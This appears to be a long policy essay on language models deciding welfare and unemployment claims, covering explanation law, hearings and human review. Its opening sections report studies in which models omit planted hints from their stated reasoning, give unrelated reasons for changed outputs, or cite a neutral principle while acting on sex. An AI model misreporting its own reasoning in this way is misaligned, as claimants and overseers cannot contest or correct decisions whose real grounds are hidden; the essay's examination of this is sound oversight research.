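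To test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually plant an influence and look for it in the explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. A hint might be a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen that answer before, or an answer key obtained through unauthorized access. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7 percent of them, with a range from 39.7 to 89.9 percent between models. A different method of classifying the same texts gave 82.6 percent overall, so the figures depend on what counts as acknowledgment.

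Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4 percent of cases, but the professor's opinion in only 53.9 percent and their own supposed earlier answer in 35.5 percent. Benefits files contain many earlier decisions and confident statements by employers, which are closer to the hints that models acknowledged least often.

Young also compared the model's working with the final answer shown to the user. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the workings but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A refusal letter is a final answer, so an agency that keeps only the letter may be discarding the more accurate account of how the model reached its decision.

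A model's written reasoning can change its decision, as a judge's can. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The obvious choice, such as Einstein, appeared more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, such as one saying to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. The obvious choice then appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of lists, depending on the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, and that explanations can differ between runs on the same input.

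When Hao and colleagues asked why the item was missing, the three models gave the inserted reason in 14, 35 and 71 percent of cases. When the inserted sentence expressed hatred of humans, the rates fell to 1, 5 and 18 percent. The models often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Listing scientists is very different from applying benefits law, and agencies don't insert sentences into their models' reasoning. But the result suggests that if an agency keeps no reasons and asks the model for them only when somebody appeals, the model may not give the actual ones.

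In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether the legal authority a model cites affects its verdict. They gave seven models the facts of European human rights cases and asked, for example, whether the facts showed a violation of the right to private life, then whether the same facts showed a violation of the ban on torture. Across this and three other legal tasks, the models named the correct authority in 67 to 100 percent of answers. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often, in 30 to 77 percent of the human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

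The same facts may violate both rights or neither, so an unchanged verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. The clearest figures come from contract questions where the correct answers were known to differ. The verdict should have changed in every case, but it changed in only 50 to 67 percent of them. The models were fairly small and each was tested on only 12 cases, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems. They are still a good reason not to treat a correct citation as proof that the rule was applied.

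*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes an incomplete explanation, which omits something that influenced the answer, from an unsound one, which cites something that did not. Tests that plant hints in the prompt mainly detect incompleteness, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. All explanations leave things out, so this is a fair objection to calling every omission a deception, but when the decision is a refusal, the omitted influence may be one that the law forbids.

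The best evidence in favor of models' explanations comes from an experiment that planted nothing. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

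gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors were right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, for example, the gain would be 30 percent, because the explanation would have removed 6 of the 20 percentage points of error. The gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so every model's explanations carried information about how it decided. They also helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This supports Pasquale and Malgieri's objection to having one system write the reasons for another's decision, but weakens the objection when a model explains its own decision.

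However, between 5 and 15 percent of explanations (around 7 percent for the larger models) were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle that one should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A claimant who received that explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex had affected the decision.

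Pasquale and Malgieri's third step therefore holds in a weaker form. A model's account of its own decision is informative on average, but an appeal is always about a particular case, where nobody can rely on that account without further checks.

### What European law requires an explanation to contain

The leading European ruling on the content of explanations is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment had rated CK a poor risk. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, then gave CK a score that indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal, and explained only that it had weighted certain personal data equally.

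The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice held that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, because without one they cannot effectively contest the decision. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached its actual result, including why that result differed from the score it had reported to CK. On this reading, European law requires an account of how the system did reach its result, rather than a plausible account of how it might have, at least for decisions that count as solely automated. Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

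The explanation also has to be short and clear enough for the person to understand which of their data the system used and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement, and a company cannot avoid the duty by saying that its system is complex. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

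A useful explanation of a language model's decision would identify the documents the model received, the instructions and rules it had to apply, and the changes to the file that would have altered the outcome. A description of next-word prediction would be accurate but useless. The judgment is less helpful on how CK could check whether an explanation is true. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had proposed giving CK the formula, the value for each factor and a list of other scores produced by the same method. The Court did not adopt that list, so in practice a regulator or judge may have to do the checking.

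### One refusal, three letters

A hypothetical claim for unemployment benefits shows how much the form of the reasons matters. A warehouse worker resigned after a manager cut the working week from 38 hours to 12. Under the rules in this example, a worker who resigns gets benefits only with good cause, and a large cut in hours is good cause if the worker first asked for the hours back. The worker told the agency, "I told my supervisor nobody can live on 12 hours." The file also contains the agency's refusal of an earlier claim by the same worker, and the model refuses the new claim because of it. Had the file not contained that refusal, the model would have treated the remark to the supervisor as a request for the hours back and granted the claim.

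The agency could send boilerplate:

> We have refused your claim because you do not meet the eligibility requirements of state law. You may appeal within 11 days.

The worker learns from this only that an appeal is possible. But the defect is obvious, and a court can send the case back for lack of findings, as one did in Barbieri's case.

A model could write something far more polished:

> We know that losing most of your hours was difficult, and we considered your statement carefully. A worker who resigns must show good cause. When you spoke to your supervisor, you expressed frustration with the new schedule but did not ask for your former hours back. You therefore left without giving your employer a chance to resolve the problem, so we cannot pay benefits.

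This letter applies the right rule to the right facts, and a court that asked only whether the reasons were reasonable would probably uphold it. But the letter is unfaithful because it leaves out the old refusal. If it went out automatically, its claim of careful consideration is also untrue. Merits review could still correct the result, so the danger is greater for a worker who finds the letter convincing and doesn't appeal.

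A contestable letter would be less graceful:

> You resigned on March 3, after your employer cut your week from 38 hours to 12. You did not first ask for the hours back. Our evidence was your employer's report, your statement of March 10 and your wage records. The file also contained our refusal of your 2024 claim. We had no statement from your supervisor. A worker who resigns receives benefits only with good cause, and a large cut in hours is good cause if the worker first asked for the hours back. This is our only ground for refusal. A message or witness statement showing that you asked for more hours before March 3 would have changed the result. We added such a message to a copy of your file, and the system granted the claim.

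Each part gives the worker something to dispute or supply. The worker can say that the remark was a request, ask a colleague for a statement, or question why a 2024 refusal was in the file. The sentence identifying the only ground protects against a second refusal like the one the family faced in Arunkumar V's example.

The agency should not rely on the model's own account of what the person should change. When Arunkumar V told three small models to state the change exactly, their advice worked as written in only 17 to 21 percent of cases. If a rule program makes the decision, the agency can calculate the answer from the program, but if a language model makes it, the agency has to change the file and run the same version of the model again, several times in a close case. Similar tests on many files could reveal factors that affect decisions but are missing from the stated reasons. *Walk the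 Talk?* (2025) describes one such method, which compares the facts that most affect a model's answers with the facts its explanations mention.

Another approach is to calculate the decision from the explanation itself. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system called ArgEval and tests it on treatment choices for brain tumors. A language model first turns written guidelines into arguments for and against each option and assigns each argument a strength. A fixed formula then combines the arguments that apply to a particular patient. The resulting diagram is the calculation itself, so it explains the calculation faithfully, and a correction to one argument carries over to later cases. But the diagram does not explain how a language model chose the arguments, estimated their strengths or extracted the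 patient's details. An unemployment agency that used such a system would move the unexplained judgment to an earlier stage, where its lawyers could at least inspect the results before anyone's claim depended on them.

### What the third letter still cannot reveal

The last part of the contestable letter is a counterfactual explanation, which states how the result would have differed if some fact had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask how much such explanations help someone who thinks a past decision was wrong. They are fairly pessimistic, even though they require only that the information show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review.

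The main difficulty is that many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. A rejected job applicant may be someone who would have been hired with another year's experience and would also have been hired if white. The first fact is useful for applying again, and the second for challenging the rejection. An employer choosing which to disclose will naturally prefer the first. The warehouse worker has the same problem. Every sentence in the third letter is true, but removing the old refusal is the test that would expose the fault, and the agency ran a different one. The list of evidence gives an alert reader only a clue to the fault.

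Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject a candidate who would have succeeded as a white man, but not as a white woman or as a man of the candidate's own race. Forbidden factors therefore need to be tested in combination as well as singly. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three yes-or-no factors can be changed in 7 ways and ten in 1,023.

Some errors take expert knowledge to recognize. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates as likely to have chronic fatigue, on the sensible assumption that vegan diets often contain little iron. This patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and fatigue does not apply. The explanation that a meat-eater would have received a lower rating helps only someone who knows these facts about diet, iron and thalassemia.

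Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find wrong data. If a bank has recorded someone's debts incorrectly, a statement about how low those debts would have needed to be may expose the mistake only by luck. It is simpler to show people the data and ask whether it is right. The findings in the third letter show the data, so a worker whose employer had misreported their hours would see the wrong number at once.

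Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the system, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and how the model tends to behave. The warehouse worker's caseworker might well ask what the system would decide if the 2024 refusal were left out. The limit protects privacy, because enough questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Caseworkers cost money, and critics object that nobody demands this much transparency from human institutions.

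That objection is weaker than it sounds in a benefits office, because the agency saves money by letting a model write thousands of decisions, and running one file again costs little. The test is limited, however, when an official signs the decision. Removing a page from the file can show that the model would have recommended a grant, but not whether the official would have signed one. Huang and Grote set this complication aside by assuming full automation.

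## The right to be heard, and whether the hearer must be human

Suppose the warehouse worker replies to the letter that the remark about living on 12 hours was a request for the old hours back, and that a colleague heard it. The right to be heard requires the decider to consider whether that reply changes the result. In *Decisions made by AI*, an article for Canadian lawyers, Falco (2025) treats it as an open question whether the right includes a hearing before other people, and notes that nobody has yet tested in court whether claimants can legitimately expect human oversight.

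### Which parts need a person

The right to be heard has four parts: notice, a chance to answer, a decider who considers the answer, and a decider without bias. Notice does not need a human author, because the worker has to learn which facts count against the claim, and a model can write them down as well as an official can, provided the letter is accurate. A chance to answer does not obviously need a human listener either. A model can take a statement at midnight in the worker's own language and, unlike a paper form, ask follow-up questions such as what the supervisor said next.

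It is harder to say whether a model can consider the worker's answer. If considering is a mental act, as the majority in Pintarich thought deciding was, a model may be unable to do it. If it means that a good answer changes the result and a bad one doesn't, an agency can test whether a model does it. The second meaning is more useful to the worker, who cannot inspect an official's mind either.

American law already lets one person take the evidence and another decide. In Morgan v. United States (1936), the Supreme Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but it allowed subordinates to collect and sift the testimony as long as the decider considered it. Nevada's appeals tool almost reverses this, because it proposes a ruling before the referee, the only person who heard the testimony, has weighed it. According to a report quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025),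 a referee who disagrees revises the draft, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

Bias is harder to detect in a model because it has no connections with the parties, and only tests on many files will show whether it favours one kind of claimant. A separate rule usually bars people from hearing challenges to decisions they helped to make. A model that refused a claim and then reviews the claimant's objection arguably breaks that rule, even if the agency starts a new session.

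### Goldberg and Mathews

The modern American law on hearings starts with *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a U.S. Supreme Court case about welfare payments in New York City. One of the people who sued, Juan DeJesus, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The city had not required notice or a hearing before payments were stopped. After the lawsuits began, it started sending recipients a letter with its reasons and gave them seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. Recipients could send a written statement but could not appear in person, bring witnesses or question anyone. They could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

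The Court held that before stopping welfare, the city had to let recipients present their case orally to the decider and confront the witnesses against them. The decider had to be impartial, give reasons and identify the evidence. The Court did not require a full trial or a free lawyer. It thought written statements were inadequate partly because many recipients could not write well, and partly because a speaker can adapt to whatever seems to trouble the decider. A model could meet much of that concern by conversing with the claimant, but not by only reading the file.

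Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court refused to extend the same protection to Social Security disability payments. It set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the safeguard would take.

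George Eldridge lost by six votes to two. The Court reasoned that people do not have to be poor to receive disability payments, as they do for welfare, and that doctors' reports usually settle disability cases, so whether the claimant seems truthful matters less. A claimant who won the later hearing also received full back payment.

### What a $300 hearing leaves out

The three factors invite arithmetic. Take an invented benefit worth $10,000, and a hearing that reduces the risk of a wrongful refusal by three percentage points:

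expected loss avoided = 0.03 × $10,000 = $300

A human hearing that avoids $300 of expected loss is worth holding if it costs $200, but not if it costs $400. Suppose a model could hear the claimant for $5 and reduce the risk of error by 2.5 points, avoiding $250 of expected loss. Choosing the $200 human hearing instead would avoid another $50 of loss but cost another $195. On these figures, everyone would get a hearing under the Mathews test, but almost always from a model.

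The calculation counts only the amount of the check as the loss. A person who misses the rent may also lose a home, and if the refusal causes a further $15,000 of harm, the same hearing avoids an average loss of $750. The $300 is also an average over 100 people, of whom 97 gain nothing from the hearing and three get back $10,000 each. An agency with thousands of claims can reasonably think in averages, but an average is less relevant to a person with only one claim.

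Usually nobody knows the three percentage points, either. In Mathews, the two sides calculated error rates of 58.6 percent and 3.3 percent for the same system, the first as a share of appealed decisions and the second as a share of all decisions. Agencies that use models could get a better estimate by having experts decide a random sample of the same files. The estimate has to be a net figure, because a hearing can also turn a correct refusal into a wrong grant.

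The formula's largest omission is any value a hearing has apart from its effect on the result, such as the respect it shows to someone who loses. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made this objection in 1976, soon after the judgment, arguing that the Court treated accuracy as the sole purpose of procedure.

Mathews does help to decide how much protection each use of AI deserves. Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, object to rules that require the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI, and would instead apply more scrutiny to more autonomous systems. A program that turns scanned pages into text and a program that refuses claims can both affect the outcome, but only the second comes close to replacing the hearer.

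### The arguments for a human hearer

The law professor Aziz Huq makes the fullest case against a general right to a human decider in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq argues that no decision is purely mechanical, because people design, train and maintain every automated system, so the right can only mean that a person looks at the case after the machine has classified it. Huq finds no justification for such a right that works in general.

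One argument for a human hearer is accuracy. Huq, who is on the other side, takes its best example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Claimants often have information that the system lacks, and a human hearer can consider it.

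Huq replies that one rescued claimant does not show that human review reduces errors overall. In several studies, officials made statistical predictions of reoffending less accurate by overriding them. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew, and in some places almost doubled. Limiting review to people who lost would not solve the problem, because wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case is. Undeserving claimants, whom Huq calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will appeal too, and telling them from the Catherines takes effort and can go wrong. If the system lacks a relevant fact about many people, Huq would rather improve the system than correct its decisions one appeal at a time.

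These are good reasons to doubt that a person always helps. Martin and colleagues add that nearly half of US food stamp refusals in 2022 were incorrect or lacked proper notice. But the evidence on overrides concerns predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, while the worker's dispute is about what happened in a conversation. A model with better training data would still have no information about what the colleague heard. The worker needs a hearing to establish that, though accuracy alone is not enough reason to require a person to conduct it.

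One argument for a human hearer is that a human can decide a rule is too harsh in a particular case. Huq answers that mercy is by definition not an entitlement, so it cannot support a right. That is true of a pardon, but much discretion in benefits law is not mercy. A worker who resigned with good cause has a legal claim to unemployment benefits, and somebody has to judge what counts as good cause. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual comparison of algorithms with error-prone humans leaves out.

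Huq's position is closer to theirs than the title suggests. Huq excludes decisions with an ethical or other normative element, which he thought machines could not make then or in the foreseeable future. Language models now produce plausible judgments on such questions, so the technical part of that claim is dated. But because of the exclusion, the article does not support replacing a Nevada referee who decides what counts as misconduct.

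The dignity argument holds that having a machine process one's life as data is degrading, however accurate the result. Huq finds the word "dignity" too vague to be of much use and doubts the argument's factual premise. A claimant may have to describe personal failures to a hurried stranger who dislikes the claimant. Some users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and people on welfare, who face considerable stigma, might feel the same about a machine.

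Some surely would, but others would feel insulted, which is a reason to give claimants a choice. However, Martin and colleagues warn that if many people opt out of even simple uses of AI, the agency has to run two systems, and everyone may wait longer. Huq also admits to having no complete answer to the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, who holds that citizens owe the law allegiance only if they take part as equals. Allan's view explains why a hearing matters to someone who is bound to lose. It is less clear that equality requires a human listener as well as human lawmakers and a human in charge of the agency.

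An official who hears a case can be asked to explain the decision, and a superior can discipline or dismiss an official who behaves badly. A model faces no such consequences. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that accuracy alone cannot make power legitimate, because people also ask who made the rules, what the reasons are and whether they can get a second look. Without these, Abiri writes, algorithmic rule becomes "governance by no one".

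Huq answers that people put the reasons into the system when they design it. This works for a rule that somebody wrote down, but not well for a language model's judgment about one quarrel at work, which no designer considered. Still, a named official with the power to reverse any of the model's decisions could answer for all of them, so answerability does not require a human at every hearing. The official would need to do more than sign the decisions, and claimants would need a way to reach that official.

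The arguments from discretion and answerability are the strongest of the four. They support human control over what the loose standards mean and access to a human whom the claimant can reach, but not a right to a human hearer in every case.

### Huq's alternative and the replies to it

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a right to a human one. In statistics, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the events given an 80 percent chance do happen. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's common standards of performance, and must comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality. Courts could enforce the right, and investigators would check the system by reading its code and testing how it behaves in use. Huq calls the idea tentative and leaves most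 of the details for later work.

The right to a good system is attractive because a successful challenge would help everyone the system had treated wrongly, including people who never appealed. It offers less to Catherine Taylor, because Huq writes that the most pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her, not whether it made a mistake in her case. A system that is right 97 times in 100 might pass every test, and the people it wrongly refused would then have no complaint under this right. Even a perfect model will refuse a good claim if the employer reports the wrong wages, and Georgia's figures show how common such mistakes are. The right to a good system therefore cannot replace a chance to correct the file.

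Later writers disagree about what to add. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports Huq and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by machines. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, in addition to controls on the whole system. That combination addresses the Catherine Taylor problem but doesn't settle who must hear the challenge.

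The most recent reply, Adams-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), concedes much of Huq's case. It concludes that the European version of the right has failed on every ground offered for it, including accuracy and dignity. Adams-Prassl proposes replacing a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop", so that people frame the automated decisions and contest them. The disagreement has moved from whether a person decides each case to the stages at which people can still change the result.

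### Do models respond to the argument or the advocate?

A decision-maker who considers a party's reply has to be open to persuasion, but should not simply side with whoever writes better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how far language models meet both requirements. They chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, because a split court suggests that either outcome is defensible.

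Four models of differing skill acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, producing 1,200 arguments. The researchers tested 20 judges, which were models of various sizes with different amounts of reasoning. In each of about 24,000 trials, a judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner.

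Since chance determined which advocate argued which side, a judge that ignored the quality of the advocacy would let each advocate win half the time. The measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100 and B wins 25, the result is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the better advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 to over 90 percent of the time. For the large commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that range was about 66 to 79 percent.

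A low score can be a bad sign, because a judge that cannot follow the arguments will also be unaffected by their quality. Suttle and Lillis checked this by reversing the order in which the judge read the parties and their arguments, which should not affect who wins. The reversal changed 58 percent of the results for the judge with the lowest score, a small OpenAI model with minimal reasoning, and 11 to 18 percent for the large commercial models. Some of those changes are random, but for nearly all the judges they exceeded the variation between repeated runs without any arguments.

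The judges responded partly to legal substance. When an advocate faced a copy of itself that had also seen the real lawyers' arguments, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But the judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, so their judgments are also a weak standard.

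For a benefits agency, the danger is that one side can afford better arguments. Suppose an employer uses a strong model to contest a close claim, and the worker writes alone at the level of the weakest advocate. If the commercial models behaved as they did in the experiment, a worker who would otherwise have an even chance would win only about 21 to 34 percent of the time. Skilled advocacy sways human judges too, but Suttle and Lillis did not test any, so their results can't be used to tell whether humans or models are worse. Most benefit claims are easier to decide than a split appeal, and newer models may be steadier. An agency could reduce the risk by helping workers write their answers, and by running each case with the two sides' arguments in both orders and sending it to a person if the result changed. It could also require the model to ask questions, as a Nevada examiner must, rather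 than just weigh what the parties submit.

Many claimants face no opponent and are only asking the agency to reconsider. Suttle and Lillis tested something similar by having each model decide a case without arguments and then giving it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when given only the new argument, but in 55 percent when the conversation also included its first decision. GPT-5.1 changed its answer slightly less often when its first decision was included, in 11 percent of trials rather than 17. An official who reconsiders a colleague's decision may also be swayed by seeing it, but with models, even the direction of the effect could vary by supplier. A claimant's chances on reconsideration could therefore depend on which model the agency uses and whether the prompt includes the earlier refusal.

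### How fair people find a machine judge

The dignity argument depends partly on how people feel about machine adjudicators. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia gave laypeople short descriptions of legal proceedings that varied in whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. With everything else equal, participants rated the human judge as fairer. But hearings and interpretable decisions also raised the ratings, and an AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither.

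Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), found that people expected an algorithm to be cheaper and faster than a human judge. But they trusted the human judge more, and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A dispute over a missing wage record may therefore be easier to leave to an algorithm than a dispute over why somebody left a job.

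Participants in both studies judged imagined cases, and none had to argue their own case to a language model. People might rate a model that replies patiently to every point higher than the AI judges described in the studies, or lower once it had refused them. High ratings would also need careful interpretation. Huq notes that other scholars have challenged the evidence, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, that people who feel heard are more likely to obey the law. A model can easily make people feel heard with a sentence such as "we considered your statement carefully", so an agency that measured only satisfaction could improve its score without letting what people say change any result.

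### When a later hearing comes too late

A person can hear the claimant before or after a refusal takes effect. An earlier hearing costs more because the agency has to offer it to everyone it proposes to refuse, while many people never ask for a later one. The Court in Mathews accepted a later hearing because, if the agency pays all the missing money after a successful appeal, the claimant has in theory lost only time.

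Eldridge's own case shows the harm that waiting can do. Disability claimants at the time waited more than a year between the end of their payments and a decision after a hearing. According to the dissent, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the family had to sleep in one bed. Back payment would not have returned the house. The majority distinguished welfare from disability by the program's purpose, but whether people can wait depends on their savings.

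A later hearing comes too late if the person cannot live through the wait, or if winning cannot undo the harm, as with an eviction, a deportation or a missed treatment. It also comes too late if the evidence is gone, for example if the warehouse worker's colleague has moved away and forgotten the conversation. A patient in Medicare's pilot who cannot risk having to pay the bill never reaches an independent review.

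An agency can avoid much of this harm by continuing to pay until the hearing. Federal officials had already planned such a rule for one welfare program when the Supreme Court decided Goldberg. The rule protects people whom the agency wants to cut off but does nothing for new applicants, who have no payments to continue. The Court has never held that applicants have the same constitutional protection as people already receiving a benefit, although statutes often give applicants a hearing. A new applicant with no savings can run out of money just as fast. To prevent the same harm, the agency would have to hear that person before refusing, or soon enough afterwards to resolve the case before the rent is due.

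## What makes human review more than a signature

An applicant who cannot wait for an appeal depends on the official who checks the model's draft before the refusal goes out. Organizations nearly always say that someone checks. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), from Britain's data protection regulator, cites a government survey in which 84 percent of businesses that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and 2 percent reported no oversight.

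The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated scores in hiring believed their managers made the decisions, but managers often seemed not to read low-scoring candidates' answers before rejecting them. In one case study, a manager who had been trained to review everyone concentrated on the candidates marked green and only glanced at those marked red, who most needed a second look.

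### Six conditions that an outsider can check

The British test of "meaningful human involvement" is open to interpretation, so the regulator has tried to define it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, asks for a trained person who understands the system's limits, considers the relevant data and has the authority to change the result. That person must review every case before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough, and the organization should keep a record of what the person did. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

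The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the authority that supervises the EU institutions' own use of data, adds enough time and freedom from fear of the consequences. With independence from the first decision, that makes six conditions, and an outsider can check each of them:

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Power to change the result | Whether the official can issue the opposite decision, and whether anyone ever has |
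| Enough time | Logged minutes per case, against the time a careful reader needs for the same files |
| The full file | Whether the official opened the original documents or only the model's summary |
| Relevant skill | Training in the law, and the share of known mistakes the official finds in test cases |
| Independence | Whether the official took part in the first decision, or formed a view before seeing the model's |
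| No penalty for disagreeing | Targets, appraisals and extra paperwork that fall only on officials who disagree |

The time an official spends on a file is the easiest part of a review to check. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so reading a 6,000-word file once takes about 25 minutes, before the official compares anything with the statute.

Poland's job centers failed to meet several conditions for meaningful human review. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had the power to override it. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes advisers with too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to step in. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

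Officials can feel pressure from their managers even when nothing is prohibited. The EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. An official who knows that the agency wants to spend less may likewise put savings ahead of fairness, even without a written target.

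The conditions matter just as much when someone requests human review. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* treats this review as a separate safeguard that applies after a solely automated decision, but still requires the reviewer to be able to change the result.

### What override rates and review times show

The obvious test of whether officials really review a system's output is how often they change it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, an outside audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that helps them assess the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers had changed only 0.58 percent of an algorithm's classifications.

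A low override rate can mean that the officials are careless or that the system is good. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 drafts and change 50. In the first office, the model made 50 mistakes and the officials found them all. In the second, it made 100 mistakes, of which the officials corrected 40, and they also changed 10 drafts that were right. The second office sends out 70 wrong decisions and the first sends out none, but both have an override rate of 5 percent. In general:

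override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong drafts that officials correct, and w is the share of correct drafts that they make wrong.

The override rate becomes informative once e, the model's error rate, has been measured separately, for instance by having experts decide a random sample of the same files. Officials cannot correct more mistakes than the number of drafts they change, so c, the share of mistakes they correct, is at most the override rate divided by e. If the model is wrong in 10 percent of cases and officials change 5 percent, they correct at most half of its mistakes. If the Polish algorithm had been wrong in 10 percent of cases, advisers would have corrected no more than 6 percent of its mistakes. A high override rate does not prove that review is good either, because officials in several of the studies Huq cites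 made predictions worse by overriding them.

Review times can show sooner whether a person really reviewed a decision. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first flagged requests where the test did not match the diagnosis. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments to doctors and denied nobody care, because the patients had already been treated. But nobody can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added nothing to the software's check. A long review time proves less, because a file can stay open on a screen while the reviewer does something else.

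In European law, a decision can count as solely automated if the human reviewer routinely agrees with the system's output. The British regulator has therefore told organizations that their regular risk reports should flag reviewers who keep agreeing and cannot show that they assessed the output, according to Data Protection Report (2019). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects an €825 million fine against Uber with the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

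### Seeing the model's answer first

An official with time, power and the whole file can still agree too readily with a model because they see its answer first. Psychologists call this pull of an initial answer on later judgments anchoring. Unlike automation bias, it doesn't require the reviewer to trust machines. A colleague's opinion or an arbitrary number can have the same effect.

In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell sharply at every level of experience. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category in about 82 percent of cases when the suggestion was right and about 46 percent when it was wrong. Beginners fell to about 20 percent, so experience helped, but not nearly enough to prevent the errors.

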